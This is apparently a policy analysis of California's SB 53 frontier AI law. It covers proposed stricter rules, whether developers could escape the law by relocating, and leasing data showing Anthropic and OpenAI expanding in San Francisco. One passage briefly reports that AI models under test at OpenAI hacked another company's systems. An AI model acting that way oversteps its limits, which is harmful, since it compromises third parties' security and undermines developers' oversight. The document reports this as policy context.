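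The September executive order sped up both laws but put no new duties on developers. It gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish criteria for approving verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027, to begin the work on auditors.

On November 18, Newsom released the recommendations that the order requested. They would change the nature of the law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing while a company trains, develops and deploys a model. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

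Lost Coast Outpost describes further proposals that would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident and restore the whistleblower protection that contractors lost in 2025. The state would also license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, since an auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

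These rules would cost companies much more than SB 53 does. The state would set the standard and an outsider would check compliance, so a company could no longer keep its costs down by promising little. A forced shutdown, or a limit on using AI to build better AI, could cost a leading developer more than any fine in SB 53 or SB 1047. If trade groups warn that this package will drive companies out of California, legislators cannot dismiss the warning by pointing out how little SB 53 costs.

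None of the recommendations had become law by the start of December 2026. Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them, and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, and the legislature that takes office on December 7 will probably decide whether the recommendations become law. Becerra has called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

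## Whether moving would avoid the law and whether companies have moved

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the company has its offices, so a developer cannot escape the law merely by moving its headquarters to Texas. *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a guide by the law firm Baker Botts, predicts that California will apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it already does with other laws. Wiener made the same point about SB 1047 in 2024.

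### How far California can reach

The Attorney General enforces SB 53 by suing, and a court will hear the case only if the company has enough connection to California. Deliberately doing business in a state is generally enough for a lawsuit about that business. A developer that moved to Texas would still have such a connection if it kept selling subscriptions to Californians or kept a laboratory in San Francisco. The whistleblower protections would also still cover safety staff at that laboratory.

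| What the company does | Would SB 53 still apply? |
|---|---|
| Incorporates in another state but keeps its offices in California | Yes |
| Moves its headquarters but keeps a laboratory in California | Yes |
| Moves all its staff but keeps selling to Californians | Very probably, though it could challenge some duties more easily |
| Moves all its staff and stops selling to Californians | On paper, but California would struggle to enforce it |

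Representative Lofgren warned in 2024 that companies might incorporate outside California. Anthropic is already incorporated in Delaware and has its principal offices in San Francisco, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17 ahead of its stock market listing.

A company that moved its staff but kept its Californian customers could still argue that SB 53 violates the US Constitution, which limits how far a state may burden commerce between states. Baker Botts expects that a growing number of state AI laws could invite such lawsuits. California has a helpful precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

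But the pork law regulated a product sold in California, while SB 53 also requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use only internally. A developer in Texas could argue that California has no authority to regulate what happens inside a Texas office. A court might accept that argument and still require the company to publish a transparency report for each model it sells to Californians.

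The surest way to avoid SB 53 is to leave California and stop selling there, which would be expensive. A company with $500 million in revenue that made 2% of its sales to Californians would lose $10 million a year, twice the $5 million that ten compliance staff might cost. California has nearly 40 million people, so it probably accounts for much more than 2% of a large AI company's sales.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

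A company that left California for New York or Chicago would face a similar law there. According to AEI, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired the other two.

The New York and Illinois laws support one part of the argument from precedent, since other states did copy California. They also weaken the case for leaving, because a Texas developer that sells nationwide has customers in all three states and might have to stop selling in all of them to avoid the laws.

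Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, the law firm Baker Botts reports, Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state and local AI laws but did not pass it. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told federal agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules "may hinder the effectiveness" of the money, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2025). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

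An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or a court would have to strike SB 53 down. The law had survived efforts to override it as of November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement it. If Congress did override it, companies would have even less reason to move, because SB 53 would no longer bind them even in San Francisco.

The funding rule is different because it could make a company's location matter. A developer that depended on federal grants might do better in a state with fewer AI rules. The leading developers, however, raise large sums privately. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026.

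### Where Anthropic and OpenAI have put their offices

Anthropic and OpenAI are the best test of the prediction because both are based in San Francisco and frontier models are their core business. Google, in Mountain View, and Meta, in Menlo Park, earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI law is unlikely to determine where they keep their headquarters.

In September 2025, Anthropic occupied about 230,000 square feet at 500 Howard Street, which it subleased from Slack. On September 23, six days before Newsom signed SB 53, The Real Deal's *Anthropic expands HQ amid hopes of AI-fueled office rebound* (2025) reported that the company was taking another 100,000 square feet across the street. Anthropic had already endorsed the bill and could see that it was likely to become law.

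In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, Anthropic leased all 420,000 square feet of 300 Howard Street for 13 years, SFist (2026) reported. It then leased three floors at 400 Howard Street. Malone Méndez (2026) wrote that Anthropic signed both leases to prepare for the end of its existing ones, which would make them partly replacements. But within days it also signed a long-term lease for 500 Howard Street, the building it had been expected to leave. By April it had more than 900,000 square feet in the city, nearly three times what it had in September, according to CoStar News' *How Anthropic is growing its office empire in downtown San Francisco* (2026).

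OpenAI had even more office space, with over a million square feet in San Francisco alone. *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south* (Neely, 2026) also lists OpenAI among the companies behind major new leases in Silicon Valley, where office vacancy had fallen to 14.1%.

Anthropic has also grown quickly outside California. In July 2026 it leased a 16-story, 466,000-square-foot building in Manhattan, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). Its existing New York office had 15,000 square feet. The new building is larger than 300 Howard Street, but New York had passed its own frontier AI law, so the lease is weak evidence of an exodus to avoid SB 53.

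Anthropic made two smaller expansions outside those three states. Banker & Tradesman reports that Anthropic leased 24,000 square feet in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with room for 120 workstations, and Seattle DJC's *Anthropic expands footprint at Dexter Yard* (2026) describes its growth in Seattle. Both offices are near large pools of AI researchers and engineers, which is probably enough to explain their locations.

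Office space is only a rough guide to where people work. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). SFist reported that 1,300 of Anthropic's 2,500 employees worked in San Francisco in January 2026. Even if that share has since fallen, the company could still have added many jobs in the city.

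### The Bay Area's AI boom

The wider office market also shows no sign of companies leaving. Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet in San Francisco from January to mid-June 2026. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) reports that the full-year total could reach 15.3 million, comparable to the city's 1996 peak.

Demand for office space in San Francisco has also been strong compared with other cities. AI companies accounted for 46% of the office space US technology companies sought in mid-2026, and Dina (2026), in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*, reports that one San Francisco district attracted a quarter of the AI companies' demand. Neely (2026), in *San Francisco is only US gateway market to eclipse pre-pandemic office demand*, found that demand in San Francisco was ahead of New York's. Both articles use data from VTS,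 a property software company.

Estimates of office vacancy are less consistent. CBRE, a property services company, found that San Francisco's rate fell from 34.7% to 29.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026) calls this the largest improvement in the country. But Kaufman cites November data from Yardi, a property data company, that put vacancy at 26.8%, up slightly over the year and the highest among the 25 largest US markets. CoStar's figure was below 20%.

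The companies that report office vacancies count different buildings. According to Kaufman, AI companies want the best offices on a few streets, while older buildings elsewhere stay empty. Even on Yardi's figures, it would be wrong to blame SB 53 for the empty offices, since San Francisco had a severe glut of them before the law existed.

Good data on hiring by region is harder to find. CBRE expects the Bay Area to gain more than 50,000 AI workers by 2030, according to Malone Méndez, but this is a forecast, and CBRE earns money from leasing offices. Measured data is available for house prices. Kaufman reports that the median price of a single-family home in San Francisco rose 29% in a year to $2.39 million in October 2026, and that AI employees were borrowing against their shares to make cash offers.

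That is an increase of about $540,000. OpenAI's Jason Kwon predicted in 2024 that SB 1047 would make engineers leave California. An engineer who leaves San Francisco in 2027 is much more likely to leave because of house prices than because of transparency reports.

### The reasons companies gave for moving

The most prominent threat to leave came from OpenAI and was not a reaction to SB 53, though its timing could suggest otherwise. On September 9, 2025, less than three weeks before Newsom signed the law, SFist (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option.

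The dispute was about OpenAI's plan to reorganize its business, which had started as a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that the executives had discussed moving if the state put up regulatory obstacles, and that $19 billion in funding was at risk. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move.

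On October 27, four weeks after SB 53 was signed, OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its new for-profit corporation in California. It also said it would keep hiring and expanding its offices there. In return, the Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

The agreement makes OpenAI's later behavior harder to interpret, because the company may be staying partly to keep its promise. It could still leave, since the promise is subject to its directors' legal duties. But the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to relocate either headquarters, so legislators would probably get some warning of a headquarters move, the most visible kind of departure. They might get none if OpenAI moved its researchers but kept its headquarters in California.

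Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops frontier models, did move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas. When he announced the moves in July 2024, he blamed a new California law that stopped schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. AI regulation was evidently not his reason, since he supported SB 1047 a month later.

Taxes are another possible reason to leave. A ballot initiative proposed in 2025 would impose a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, the same day SB 53 took effect. A founder worth $10 billion could have saved up to $500 million by moving before that date, which is 500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A billionaire's departure at the end of 2025 is therefore poor evidence that AI regulation drives people away. Founders can also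 leave the state without moving their companies.

None of these moves or threats was attributed to SB 53. A company might hide its real reason, but one that wanted legislators to repeal the law would have a strong incentive to cite the law as its reason.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

The developers that welcomed SB 53 in 2025 have since treated it as something to comply with and, in OpenAI's case, to extend.

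On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models while developers were still training or evaluating them. The request came after models that OpenAI was testing hacked another company without triggering the law's reporting rules.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no major AI developer had previously called for changes to SB 53. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor unreleased models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

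OpenAI's request to expand SB 53 is good evidence that the company could tolerate the law, but it does not show how OpenAI would react to a much more burdensome one. OpenAI also had its own reasons to make the request. The incident had embarrassed the company, California was likely to respond anyway, and by moving first OpenAI could propose a narrow definition of what developers would have to watch for. Its rivals would also have to follow the new rules.

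### What the figures could hide

A company can move its headquarters while most of its work stays. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, kept its large factory in Fremont, and in 2023 announced a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. A list of companies that have left California would include Tesla, though many of its engineers stayed in the state. The list would also miss a company that kept its address in San Francisco but put its next laboratory in another state.

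The AI boom could hide a small loss in the leasing figures. If SB 53 had persuaded companies to put 300,000 square feet of offices elsewhere in the first half of 2026, the loss would equal less than 5% of what tenants leased in San Francisco in that period, too little to notice in the totals. The figures can therefore rule out a large exodus, but they cannot show that the law had no effect.

Startups founded in other states are even harder to count, and investment totals don't help much. Kaufman reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received more than half of all venture capital invested in California in 2026, so the state's total could rise even if many founders had started going elsewhere. A better test would compare California's share of new AI companies before and after the law, excluding those two. Even then, a fall in the share might be due more to rents than to SB 53.

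SB 53 had also been in force for only eleven months at the start of December 2026, and companies plan offices years ahead. Anthropic's 13-year lease shows what the company expected in January 2026, after it had read the law, but a tenant can sublet a building it no longer wants. Anthropic subleased its own headquarters after Slack's new owner put the building on the market.
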